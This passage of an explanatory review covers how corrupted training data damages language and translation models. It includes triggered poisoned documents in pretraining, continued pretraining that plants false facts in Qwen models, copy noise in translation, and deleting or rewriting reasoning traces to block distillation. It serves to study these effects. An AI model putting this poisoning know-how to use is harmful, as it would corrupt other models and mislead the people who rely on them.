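Halder and colleagues measured damage by perplexity on clean text, which is the exponential of the average loss. D is the relative increase in perplexity over a model of the same design trained for equally long on clean data. If corruption raises the loss from 2.90 to 2.95 nats, perplexity goes from 18.2 to 19.1, and D is about 5%.

The models followed the design of OLMo, an openly released family of language models, and trained on English web pages. Every poisoned document imitated a conversation in which the user's message was one unusual character repeated ten times. The assistant replied with random bytes in one set of runs and with a French translation of the opening of an English document in the other. The researchers inserted whole poisoned documents at random places among the clean ones and measured the poisoning ratio as the poisoned share of all tokens,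 so ten poisoned tokens for every hundred clean ones make a ratio of 9.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 135 million | 8.7 billion |
| 388 million | 12.8 billion |
| 490 million | 13.9 billion |
| 774 million | 16.5 billion |
| 1.29 billion | 39.9 billion |

The largest model was trained on twice as many tokens as the researchers' formula gives for its size, so differences between it and the others may come from longer training as well as size.

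Both kinds of corruption raised perplexity on clean text, and the increase grew with the ratio of corrupted text. For both kinds, the exponent of the power law relating the increase to the ratio varied between models and changed during training. With random bytes, the exponent started near 1 in all the models. It then fell towards zero in the smaller models, so the amount of corruption mattered less and less, and rose above 1 in the larger ones. The power law was also more stable in the larger models, for both French and random bytes.

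Random bytes and French followed the same trigger, so both can be distinguished from ordinary web pages. The damage is therefore very unlikely to have come from overlap with clean text. One likely source is the reduction in clean text. The poisoned and clean runs processed the same total number of tokens, so a run with 5% poison processed 5% less clean text. Removing a small amount of text should raise the loss roughly in proportion, which alone would produce an exponent near 1. Comparing the poisoned run with a clean run shortened by 5% would show how much of the damage came from the poison itself.

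In Ru and colleagues' experiments with separate blocks of random tokens, damage also grew nearly in proportion to the share of corrupted text. The results imply an exponent of roughly 1.2, but this estimate is imprecise because it comes from two rounded figures, each from a single run.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the success of a backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

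### Why one might expect a square

Halder and colleagues proved that damage should normally grow with the square of the ratio if the loss is smooth and training reaches the best possible model. The argument is easiest to follow for a model with one parameter.

1. On clean data, the loss is lowest at some value of the parameter. Close to that value, the loss curve looks like the bottom of a bowl. Moving the parameter a distance s raises the clean loss by ½ · h · s², where h measures how sharply the bowl curves.
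2. Corrupt data pull the parameter away from this value with a force e · g. Here g is the slope of the loss on corrupt data.
3. The clean data pull it back with a force of about h · s. The two forces balance at s = e · g/h, so the shift is proportional to the ratio.
4. Putting this shift into the first formula gives damage of e² · g²/(2h).

Doubling the ratio doubles the shift and quadruples the damage. The earlier example of a word with a probability of 0.90 in clean data and 0.10 in bad data follows this pattern closely. A ratio of 1% raises the average loss on clean data by 0.00034 nats, and a ratio of 2% raises it by 0.00130 nats, 3.8 times as much.

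The same result holds for any number of parameters, as long as the clean loss curves upwards in every direction around the best model. Under these conditions the leading exponent can't be a fraction.

The exponent is 1 if the model is not at a minimum of the test loss, as when training stops early or the model has fitted the quirks of a limited sample. A small shift in the model's parameters then changes the test loss by the slope times the distance moved, which is proportional to e.

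Damage also grows nearly in proportion to the ratio when clean data makes the next word almost certain. If a word always follows in clean data and never in bad data, the best prediction gives it a probability of 1 − e, where e is the ratio. The clean loss is then −ln(1 − e), or 0.010 nats at a ratio of 1% and 0.020 at 2%. The clean loss keeps falling all the way to a probability of 1, so the curve has no flat bottom where small errors would add very little loss. The same is true of random tokens scattered through real documents, which is why the increase expected from them in the previous section was nearly proportional to the ratio.

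### How heavy tails can produce fractions

These exceptions still give a whole-number exponent. To explain fractional exponents, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model whose data have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter. The chance that an example's size exceeds t is 1/t^q, so a smaller q makes extreme values more common. When q is 2, one example in 100 is larger than 10 and one in 10,000 is larger than 100.

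Clipping values above a cutoff c limits how far each poisoned example can pull the learner's answer from the truth. Lowering the cutoff tightens this limit but discards more real information from large clean examples. The best cutoff therefore rises as the share of poisoned examples falls. Because the best cutoff changes with that share, the argument that damage grows with the square of the share no longer applies.

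Leaving out constants, the damage is

- with plenty of data for every parameter: (1/c^(q−1) + e · c)²
- with only a few examples for each parameter: 1/c^q + e · c²

In both formulas, the first term is the error from clipping clean data and the second is the effect of the poison. With plenty of data, every parameter receives many clean and many poisoned examples, and the clean ones dilute the poison's effect to e · c, which is then squared. With few examples, most parameters receive no poison. A share of them proportional to e receives a poisoned example and has too little clean data to outweigh it, and each of these is wrong by an amount proportional to c. The ratio therefore affects how many parameters are wrong but not how large each error is. Similarly, a tiny overall poisoning ratio can be a large local one where clean data are scarce.

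Choosing the best cutoff for each ratio makes the damage proportional to e^(2 − 2/q) with plenty of data and to e^(q/(q+2)) with few examples. With q at 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5:

| | Best cutoff at 1% | Damage at 1% | Best cutoff at 4% | Damage at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | 10 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Few examples for each parameter | 3.2 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 0.40 |

Quadrupling the ratio quadruples the damage in the first case but only doubles it in the second. As q grows and extremes become rarer, the exponents approach 2 and 1, so damage again grows with the square of the ratio when data are plentiful. Simulations matched both formulas for values of q between 1.5 and 4.

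### From the simplified model to language models

Language models don't clip their data like this, but Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time serves as the cutoff. A network learns quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply and slowly in directions where it is almost flat. With longer training, the model learns more from the clean data, but the poison also pushes it further along the flat directions, where little holds it back.

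Suppose that the unfinished clean learning shrinks with training time T as 1/T^β and the poison's push grows as T^γ. At the training time when the two effects balance, the exponent is

a = 2β/(β + γ)

With β at 1 and γ at 0.5, the formula gives 1.33. It gives a value between 1 and 2 whenever the model learns the clean signal faster than the poison builds up. The researchers propose this as the explanation for the larger models. They think the main effect in the smaller models is the mismatch between the training loss and the test loss, which is the slope described above.

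The explanation requires an unusually large number of nearly flat directions, and Halder and colleagues found signs of them. In a model with 168 million parameters, the share of directions with curvature below x grew roughly as x^0.30. Putting 0.30 into their full formula, with their neutral settings for everything else, gives an exponent of about 1.13, which means that doubling the ratio multiplies the damage by 2.2. This is a weak test of the theory because the measurement comes from a small model and the formula is meant for large ones. An exponent that close to 1 would also be hard to distinguish from the effect of losing clean text.

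Halder and colleagues call their account a plausible mechanism rather than a complete explanation, because several of its assumptions have no experimental support yet. They also assume that training ends close to the point where the two effects balance, although that point changes with the ratio.

The fitted law may not hold when the share of corrupted text is very small, because damage there could start to follow the law for models with few training examples per parameter. That law usually has a lower exponent, so damage would shrink more slowly than the fitted law predicts. A developer who measured the damage at 5% corruption and extrapolated to 0.01% could then underestimate it.

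### The exponent in the student experiment

Liu and colleagues reported that AUC dropped two to three times as much at a ratio of 50% as at 5%. If damage grows as a power of the ratio, the exponent is between 0.30 (for a doubling) and 0.48 (for a tripling). By this measure, damage to the student models grew much more slowly than damage to the larger language models.

A limit on how far AUC can fall may explain much of the difference. If a model starts with an AUC of 0.70 and loses 2% of that value for each percentage point of corruption, the loss is 10% at a corruption ratio of 5%. At a ratio of about 14%, the loss reaches 28.6%, which leaves an AUC of 0.50, the level of random guessing, and further corruption makes it no worse. The loss therefore grows only 2.9-fold between ratios of 5% and 50%, which looks like an exponent of 0.46, although the damage was proportional to the ratio until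 AUC reached its limit. Perplexity has no such limit anywhere near the values in Halder and colleagues' experiment.

The two measures also respond to different errors. Perplexity rises whenever the predicted probabilities get worse, even if their ranking, and therefore the AUC, doesn't change. The power law for language models describes small amounts of corruption, while the ratios in the student experiment started at 5%.

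In the student experiment, the exponent varies widely between conditions. Under hint abuse, it is 0.10 for AFM in the skill split and 0.71 for DKT in the student split, though DKT's losses were small enough to be due to chance. The range of 0.3 to 0.5 therefore summarizes one experiment at high ratios and is unsafe for predicting the damage at 0.5% or 1%.

### False facts at ratios up to 100%

Corrupted text can also change a model's answer to a particular question. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 well-established facts. The passages imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts and other kinds of text. Some gave the right answer and others a plausible wrong one, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for the rubber object that hockey players hit. The poisoning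 ratio was the share of passages with the wrong answer.

The last column below gives the average preference in the final layer of a 36-layer model, converted from logarithms:

| Ratio | Planted wrong answers, all four models | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | right answer 20 to 55 times as likely |
| 50% | 27–33% | wrong answer 4.5 times as likely |
| 90% | over 55% | wrong answer 90 times as likely |
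| 100% | over 55% | wrong answer 1,500 times as likely |

The largest model had the highest rate of planted answers, about 64%. The share of replies that matched neither the correct nor the planted answer mostly stayed between 25% and 35% at every ratio, so the planted answers mainly replaced correct ones.

The share of planted answers grew roughly in proportion to the poisoning ratio, with an exponent of about 0.9 between the midpoints of the ranges at 10% and 50%. The interpretation depends on how the wrong passages were spread over the facts. If a tenth of the passages about every fact were wrong, a model that always gave the likelier answer would almost never give the planted one, and it would switch to the planted answer on most facts at around 50%. If all the passages about a tenth of the facts were wrong, about a tenth of its answers would be wrong, which is close to the result. Churina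 and colleagues mention that the average at 10% hides some poisoned questions among a clean majority, which fits the second arrangement better. In that case, the passages about each fact were either all correct or all wrong, and the near-proportional growth mostly reflects the number of facts they poisoned.

Damage outside the 52 facts followed the ratio less closely. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell sharply at every ratio, including 10%, while most scores on tests of truthfulness and harmlessness barely changed. Continued training without poison also lowered the HellaSwag score, though by much less, so the narrow set of training passages was probably part of the cause.

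During training, the models' preferences stayed level for several checkpoints (saved copies of the model), then switched quickly to the wrong answers. When all the passages were wrong, preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps, or about a million tokens at the batch size used. Some facts were much easier to overturn than others, and common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.

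The average can rise smoothly even when individual facts switch suddenly like this. Each of the 52 facts accounts for less than two percentage points of the total, so the total rises gradually if they switch at different amounts of exposure. Perplexity averages over far more predictions, so it could likewise follow a smooth power law even if many individual predictions change abruptly.

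## Machine translation, where a copying pattern did far more harm than random mismatches

In machine translation, one patterned error did far more damage than random errors, the opposite of the result for the student models. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, added bad data to the training sets of German-to-English systems. Randomly mismatched sentence pairs did little harm to their neural system, but pairs that repeated the German sentence in place of its English translation ruined it.

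### Four kinds of bad sentence pair

A translation system learns from pairs of sentences, each a source sentence and its translation, the target. Khayrallah and Koehn's clean pairs contained about 83 million tokens per language, from European Parliament debates, news commentary and EU press releases. Their neural system was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer.

The researchers kept all the clean pairs and added noise equal to between 5% and 100% of the clean corpus. The poisoning ratio, which is the noise's share of the combined data, therefore ranged from 4.8% to 50%. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human translation. Trained without noise, the neural system scored 27.2.

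| Noise added | Share of all data | Mismatched sentences | Shuffled English words | German copied to the English side | English copied to the German side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 26.5 | 27.0 | 17.6 | 27.2 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 26.5 | 26.8 | 11.2 | 27.0 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 26.3 | 26.4 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 26.1 | 26.7 | 3.2 | 26.8 |
| 100% | 50% | 25.3 | 26.1 | 3.2 | 26.9 |

At the lowest noise level, copied German lowered the score by 9.6 points, and mismatched sentences lowered it by 0.7. At the highest level, the losses were 24.0 and 1.9 points. Differences of a few tenths of a point are probably due to chance, since some scores rise as the noise increases.

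The system learned to copy its input. With 20% noise, 60% of its outputs were identical to the German input, although only a sixth of the training pairs were copies. With 10% noise, 57% of the outputs were closer to the German input than to the correct English. During training, the noisy systems' scores rose and then fell, which Khayrallah and Koehn interpret as overfitting to the copies.

### The same rule in the other direction

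The last column of the table shows the effect of applying the same rule, "repeat the input", to English sentences. These copies lowered the score by at most half a point, even when they made up half of the training pairs. The system could tell English input from German by its words, so this corruption was separable, and the test contained only German input. The copied German sentences came from the clean corpus, so that corruption overlapped with the clean data and, unlike a backdoor, had no trigger to confine it.

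Copying target-language text to the source side, the harmless direction, can even help. *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes systems trained partly on such copies, which made little difference to an English-to-French system and significantly improved an English-to-German one. The gains were largest when a mark distinguished the copied text from real source sentences. The English-to-French system had learned to copy, since it easily reproduced French input, but this did not spoil its translations from English.

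Khayrallah and Koehn also added German sentences paired with French translations. These pairs follow a consistent wrong rule, yet at the 100% level they lowered the score by only 2.2 points, and only 6.7% of the outputs were in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute the small effect to subject matter, since the French pairs came from a different kind of text and the test sentences were closer to the clean data. A sentence also has many possible French translations but only one exact copy, which may also have limited the damage.

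### Why the copy beats the correct translations

Suppose that a German sentence has 50 equally good English translations, and that noise equal to 5% of the clean data affects it. A model that has learned the mixture perfectly gives these probabilities:

| | Each good translation | Each wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Copied German | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Random mismatches, drawn from a million sentences | 1.9% | 0.000005% |

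The total probability of an error is 4.8% in both rows. The copies concentrate it on one output, which becomes more likely than any correct translation. Random mismatches spread it over so many outputs that every good translation is still far more likely than any wrong one. An ideal system that picks the most likely output would lose nothing to random mismatches at this level, so the small losses that Khayrallah and Koehn found must come from imperfect learning.

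With N equally good translations and a copy share of e, the copy is the most likely output when

e > (1 − e)/N, or N > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of clean pairs for each copy. At the 5% level, the copy is more probable than any single translation when a sentence has more than 20 equally good translations. At the 20% level, this happens with more than five. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) makes the same calculation for a copy share of 1%, where the threshold is about 100 translations. Long sentences easily exceed that. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 translations of each test sentence from an English-to-French model, which together covered only a quarter of the total probability.

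*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) calls such errors "low-entropy distractors". They are rare, but they vary so little that a single bad output can be more likely than any good one. The errors need not all be identical. If a sentence has 20 equally likely good outputs and the errors are spread evenly over 10 bad ones, each bad output becomes more likely than any good one once errors exceed a third of the data.

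Random mismatches can become concentrated too, if they repeat. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 good ones. One version used 21,000 different pairs, and another used 21 pairs repeated 1,000 times each. The system trained on the repeated pairs translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as "that is what she said", presumably the sentence that the German had been paired with in training. The system trained on 21,000 different mismatches also translated the German into an unrelated sentence, so even mismatches that never repeat can cause complete failures on individual sentences.

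### How the search for a translation amplifies copying

A system can't compare all possible translations, so most use beam search, which builds a translation from left to right and keeps only the k most probable partial versions at each step. Ott and colleagues examined the probability their model gave each word in a copy of the source sentence. The first copied word had a low probability, about equal to the share of copies in the training data. After about three copied words, each further one had a probability close to 1.

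At the first word, the output could still become either a copy or a translation. Once it contains a few source-language words, it is recognizable as a copy, and a copy has only one continuation. Suppose the first copied word has a probability of 2% and each later one 99%, while every word of a real translation has 70%. For a 20-word sentence, the whole copy then has a probability of 1.7% and the whole translation 0.08%.

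A wider beam is better at finding the most probable output, but it did worse here because it was more likely to keep the improbable first word of a copy long enough for the copy to overtake the translations. In Ott and colleagues' experiments with added noise, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20 when copies made up 1% of the training data. At 10%, the score more than halved for every width they tried except a beam of one.

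Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, kept the copy noise but replaced beam search with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. This method draws 100 translations at random from the model and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. A copy in the source language resembles none of the real translations, so it is rarely picked unless copies are common in the sample. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, beam search produced copies about 50% of the time and MBR decoding less than 10%. For Arabic to German, MBR decoding scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search at some noise levels.

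Much of the damage therefore arises after training. The model can assign roughly the right probability to a copy, but beam search then turns copies from a small share of the training data into a large share of the output. The same corruption would look much milder if measured by average loss on clean text, as in the pretraining experiments. A 4.8% share of copies, learned perfectly, adds only about 0.05 nats to the loss for a whole sentence, while 5% of scattered random tokens would add about that much for every token.

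### The older system that hardly suffered

Khayrallah and Koehn trained a phrase-based system on the same data. These systems were the standard before neural networks and assemble a translation from a stored table of short phrases and their translations. Copied German lowered this system's score from 24.0 to 23.8 at the 5% level and to 21.1 at the 100% level. The system never produced more than one exact copy among about 3,000 test sentences.

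The counting argument may explain part of this. A short phrase has few good translations, so the copy has to outnumber a very common one. If "Haus" becomes "house" in 90% of clean cases, then with 5% noise "house" still has about 86% and the copy about 5%. At the 100% level the copy would lead by 50% to 45%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Khayrallah and Koehn also tuned the system's component weights on a separate set of real translations, which may have limited the damage.

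The two systems also reacted in opposite ways to real web data. When Khayrallah and Koehn added as much unfiltered web text as clean text, the phrase-based system gained 1.2 points and the neural one lost 9.9. They inspected 200 pairs of the web text by hand:

- 41% were mismatched;
- 10% had German on both sides;
- 10% had English on both sides;
- 4% were identical on both sides.

Pairs with German on both sides or identical text made up as much as 14% of the web data, or 7% of the combined training set. Adding artificial copies in similar proportions lowered translation scores by 9.6 to 16.0 points, so these pairs could account for most of the drop, even though mismatched pairs were about three times as common.

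### Transformers and more realistic mismatches

The ranking has also held for transformers, though the damage from copying varies. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained English-to-French transformers on a million clean pairs plus noise in *Error Norm Truncation*. With noise equal to 50% of the clean data, copies lowered BLEU from 36.5 to 28.6, while shuffled target words lowered it only to 35.5. The 7.9-point loss from copying is serious but much smaller than the 24.0 points that Khayrallah and Koehn found at that noise level. The newer architecture alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Müller and Sennrich also used transformers and found heavy copying. The languages and texts differed as well.

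Li and colleagues also tested a remedy that ignores a target word during training when the model assigns a high probability to a different word. This raised the score with 50% copies to 32.4. Ott and colleagues took the simpler precautions of filtering the training data and rejecting outputs that shared at least half of their words with the source, which largely prevented the loss from wide beams.

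Mismatches are harder to filter out when they resemble real translations. Meng, Wu and Monz (*How to Learn in a Noisy World?*, 2024) give an example from web data in which the biggest cause of death is alcohol poisoning in the English sentence but hunting in its supposed Dutch translation. To imitate such errors, they paired each source sentence with the wrong target sentence whose meaning was closest to it. The best of four standard filters recognised random mismatches with 76% accuracy, but all four did little better than guessing on the realistic ones.

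Meng and colleagues replaced part of the clean data with these pairs, so their percentages are shares of the whole training set. They also trained systems on the remaining clean pairs alone, which separates the harm done by bad pairs from the loss of good ones. These are the BLEU scores for one of their two ways of choosing the mismatches:

| Share replaced | German to English, with mismatches | Clean remainder only | English to Sinhala, with mismatches | Clean remainder only |
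|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.1 | 33.3 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| 30% | 32.0 | 32.7 | 18.7 | 21.0 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 32.0 | 14.2 | 20.8 |

At the highest level, the mismatches themselves lowered the score by 2.0 points for German, which had 5.8 million pairs in all, and by 6.6 points for Sinhala, which had 0.9 million. Mismatches can do substantial harm when they are plausible, numerous and part of a small dataset. These experiments didn't include random mismatches or copies, so they don't show how much of the harm came from the mismatches being plausible.

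### Large language models

Random mismatches during fine-tuning do little harm to large language models, which have usually learned a good deal about both languages before translation training. In the English-to-French experiments in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), replacing 40% of the French references with unrelated sentences lowered BLEU from 51.95 to 50.37 for Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, and from 44.80 to 42.68 for the much smaller Qwen2.

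Filtering also made little difference in most of the tests in *Just Go Parallel*. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on translation pairs at the end of its pretraining, with and without an automatic filter that removed about a quarter of the Chinese pairs and 71% of the Indonesian ones. The exception was English to Chinese, where filtering raised the score from 9.62 to 24.20. But when the prompt contained five sample translations, the unfiltered model scored 32.61 and the filtered one 32.28. The bad pairs had apparently left the model able to translate into Chinese but less likely to do so without examples. Qorib and colleagues ran each experiment once.

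None of these experiments isolated the effect of untranslated copies, so they don't show whether a large language model would suffer the collapse that Khayrallah and Koehn found. Consistent errors of another kind do spread easily. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, fine-tuned Llama-2 on English sentences paired only with word-for-word German translations. After 1,024 examples, the model translated literally in other directions too. It translated one German sentence as "The find I honestly said very annoying," while a model trained on clean data produced "I find that really annoying." A drop in quality could appear after only 32 examples.

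The same fault did less harm when the targets were in Hausa, a language in which Llama-2 had little ability. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model could not detect the fault well enough to imitate it. Faults on the source side also did much less harm than faults on the target side, and the two directions of copying showed the same difference.

Copying can appear even without copied training pairs. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 only on translation into English and then asked for translations out of English, the model often repeated the English sentence. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports similar copying during the pretraining of a multilingual model. On a word-translation test, copies rose to as much as 56.3% of outputs early in training. Correct translations of words that looked different in the two languages appeared only after about 11 billion tokens, and copying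 then declined steadily. Copying is evidently easier to learn than translation, which may be another reason untranslated training pairs do more harm than random mismatches.

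## Corrupted reasoning traces in model distillation

Language models usually solve hard problems better if they write out their reasoning first. This written reasoning, called a reasoning trace, is also useful as training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher. The student learns to predict the teacher's next token from the problem and the trace so far.

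Companies sometimes want to prevent distillation because competitors can use it to copy an expensive model's abilities cheaply. Antidistillation methods alter the reasoning traces so that customers can still follow them but student models learn less from them. Some researchers instead corrupt traces to find out which parts a student model needs. In both kinds of experiment, the damage depended heavily on which part of the trace the researchers corrupted.

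### Chosen sentences and random ones

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that deleting carefully chosen sentences from a teacher's traces harmed a student much more than deleting random ones. Their method, TARS, looks for "thought anchors", which are sentences with an unusually strong influence on the rest of a trace. Some parts of a transformer consistently attend to the same few earlier sentences, and TARS scores each sentence by how much attention it gets from these parts much later in the trace. It then deletes up to a fixed number of sentences, starting with plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", and leaves the final answer unchanged.

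The teacher in the comparison was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the student was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. TARS removed an average of 142 tokens from each trace with a limit of 5 sentences, 283 with a limit of 10, and 690 with a limit of 30. The 283 tokens removed with a limit of 10 were 21.7% of about 1,300.

Hartman and colleagues graph the accuracy losses from chosen and random deletions but don't give exact figures. The losses can't have been very large in absolute terms, because this student was already weak. In an earlier version of the paper, it scored 20.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on intact traces, while the teacher scored 73.8%.

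TARS didn't always work. It failed to lower the accuracy of any of three students on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It also had little effect on a one-billion-parameter student's MATH score, perhaps because that score was already low.

TARS tends to select plans and self-checks, so the chosen sentences differed from the random ones in type as well as influence. Deleting self-checks with low attention scores would help show whether influence or type matters more.

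Even a well-placed change may have little effect if it is very small. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that replacing 30 tokens per trace had a limited effect, and attributes this to the small number of replacements. More extensive rewriting lowered student models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to about 10%, close to guessing.

### Why a few sentences can matter so much

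Suppose a reasoning trace has 50 sentences, five of which are plans that each determine what the next nine sentences do. Deleting the five plans leaves 45 sentences of calculation with no stated reason. Deleting five sentences at random removes half a plan on average, which leaves only about four of the remaining sentences without a stated reason. By this measure, deleting the plans is about 11 times as disruptive.

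A student trained on the first kind of trace learns to calculate without planning. After training, it also has to build on its own earlier steps instead of the teacher's. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes how small deviations accumulate over a long trace until the student reaches situations that never came up in training. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 37% of 100-step traces contain no mistake, and at 2% this falls to 13%. A student can recover from a mistake it detects, but self-checks are among the first sentences that TARS removes.

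This explanation assumes that sentences that are important for the teacher are also important for the student. To test this, Hartman and colleagues had both models score the sentences in 128 of the teacher's traces. On MATH, the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 afterwards (1 is perfect agreement). Distillation brought the student's ranking closer to the teacher's, but the two rankings already mostly agreed.

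Choosing sentences by their content can also make the tampering easier to detect. If each token depends only on the m tokens before it, a deletion disturbs at most the next m tokens, however long the deleted passage was. For k deletions at positions fixed in advance, Hartman and colleagues proved that

divergence from clean text ≤ k · m · ln(1/γ)

where γ is the lowest probability that any token can have. When the choice of positions depends on the text, the limit rises by the amount of information that the text and the choice share. Random deletions don't incur this extra term. The formula gives only an upper limit, but heavy use of TARS was clearly visible in practice. On MMLU-Pro, deleting up to 5 sentences raised the perplexity of the traces by 45%, and deleting up to 30 raised it 14-fold.

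### Wrong content and disturbed order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared errors inside the steps of a trace with changes to the steps' order. Their teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, and their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much stronger model than the students in the TARS experiments. They used 4,618 traces with correct answers to mathematical problems and measured the student's average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

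The student scored 56.7% before distillation and 66.3% after training on intact traces. Training on the same number of traces with wrong final answers still brought it to 63.1%. These are the averages for the other corruptions, with the corrupted share in brackets:

| Corruption | Smaller share | Larger share | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace digits with random ones | 64.5 (20%) | 62.0 (70%) | 2.7 |
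| Remove sentences with words like "Wait" | 62.3 (20%) | 65.9 (50%) | 63.0 |
| Shuffle steps | 62.3 (33%) | 57.2 (67%) | 56.1 |
| Delete steps | 62.3 (33%) | 53.5 (67%) | 49.5 |
| Replace steps with ones from other traces | 63.7 (33%) | 52.0 (67%) | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a student needs a logically consistent order of steps and that the content of individual steps hardly matters. Their results support this when around 70% of the digits or steps are corrupted. Replacing 70% of the digits lowered the student's score by 4.3 points, while disturbing 67% of the steps lowered it by between 9.1 and 14.3 points, which is nearly all of the gain from distillation, or more than all of it. But disturbing a third of the steps did no more harm than the milder changes to content, and replacing every digit did by far the most harm.

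The percentages also refer to different things. Digits make up only part of a mathematical trace, so changing 70% of them alters much less text than moving 67% of the steps. Small differences are also unreliable because one of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, and a single question changes the overall average by 0.8 points. Chance may explain why removing 20% of the "Wait" sentences appears to do more harm than removing all of them.

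Removing all these sentences erased about a third of the student's gain from distillation (3.3 of 9.6 points), so this result may conflict less than it seems to with the results of TARS, which deletes many sentences of the same kind. A student with 32 billion parameters may also need fewer examples of self-checking than one with 3 billion. Li and colleagues did not delete an equal number of random sentences, so their experiment can't show whether the "Wait" sentences mattered more than others.

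### Why random digits did little harm until there were no others

A calculation suggests why accuracy collapsed only when every digit was random. Suppose the original trace copies a digit from one line to the next, and the corruption independently replaces some digits with random ones from 0 to 9. The two digits still match if neither is replaced. Otherwise, they match a tenth of the time.

| Digits replaced | Chance that the copy matches | Chance of each other digit | Average accuracy |
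|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 3.6% | 64.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 7.5% | 64.2% |
| 70% | 18% | 9.1% | 62.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 2.7% |

Even with 70% of the digits replaced, the correct digit is still twice as likely as any other, so a student that picks the most likely digit will copy correctly. Random mismatches in machine translation did little harm for a similar reason, because the errors were spread over many alternatives. When every digit is replaced, the correct one is no longer favoured, and the student learns that digits are unpredictable. The student could also already do arithmetic before distillation, and traces with some correct digits left may have barely disturbed that ability.

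### How random shuffling creates a pattern

Randomly shuffling the steps of a reasoning trace has a predictable result. In a trace with 20 steps, the original first step has only a 5% chance of staying first. Li and colleagues split the traces wherever the teacher changed direction or checked its work, so the later steps often began with words such as "Alternatively" or "Wait". After shuffling, most traces began with one of these later steps. The student learned this pattern, and over 92% of its answers opened with such a word, although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

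The distinction between random errors and patterned poisoning is therefore less clear for traces than for students' answers. Randomly flipping an answer in a student's record makes only that answer false, but randomly reordering a trace breaks the links between steps throughout it. A model trained on thousands of such traces learns a consistent bad habit. TARS, by contrast, follows a rule but leaves most of each trace in its original order.

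Shuffling reasoning steps is also better evidence that order matters than deleting them is. When Li and colleagues deleted every reasoning step and left only the written solution, the student's answers on AIME 2024 shrank from about 13,100 tokens to 620, which could explain much of the loss in accuracy. After full shuffling, the answers grew to about 18,100 tokens, yet accuracy still fell to slightly below its level before distillation.

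In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, randomly shuffling only 10% of the tokens in part of each trace left accuracy nearly unchanged, though more shuffling did progressively more harm. None of the traces the resulting models wrote passed an automatic validity check, a failure that measuring only final answers would have missed.

### Plausible wrong answers

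In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) replaced some of a teacher model's responses with convincing wrong ones. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general ones. Its reasoning mode was off, so the responses contained ordinary worked solutions, not long traces. For 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts, Jiang told the teacher to solve the problem but reach the wrong answer. In other runs, a second model paraphrased every response, which added noise to the wording but mostly kept the meaning.

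The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MATH-500 and HumanEval+ measure the percentage of mathematical and programming problems solved. MT-Bench rates conversations from 1 to 10.

| Change to the responses | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 |
| 5% wrong | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 |
| 15% wrong | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 |
| 30% wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 |
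| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 |

Wrong answers and paraphrasing had no consistent effect on mathematics or programming scores. Chance alone could easily move the score on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, by two points, and Jiang gives no error bars. Only the conversation scores fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. The judge was the model the student had started from, which could have affected the ratings.

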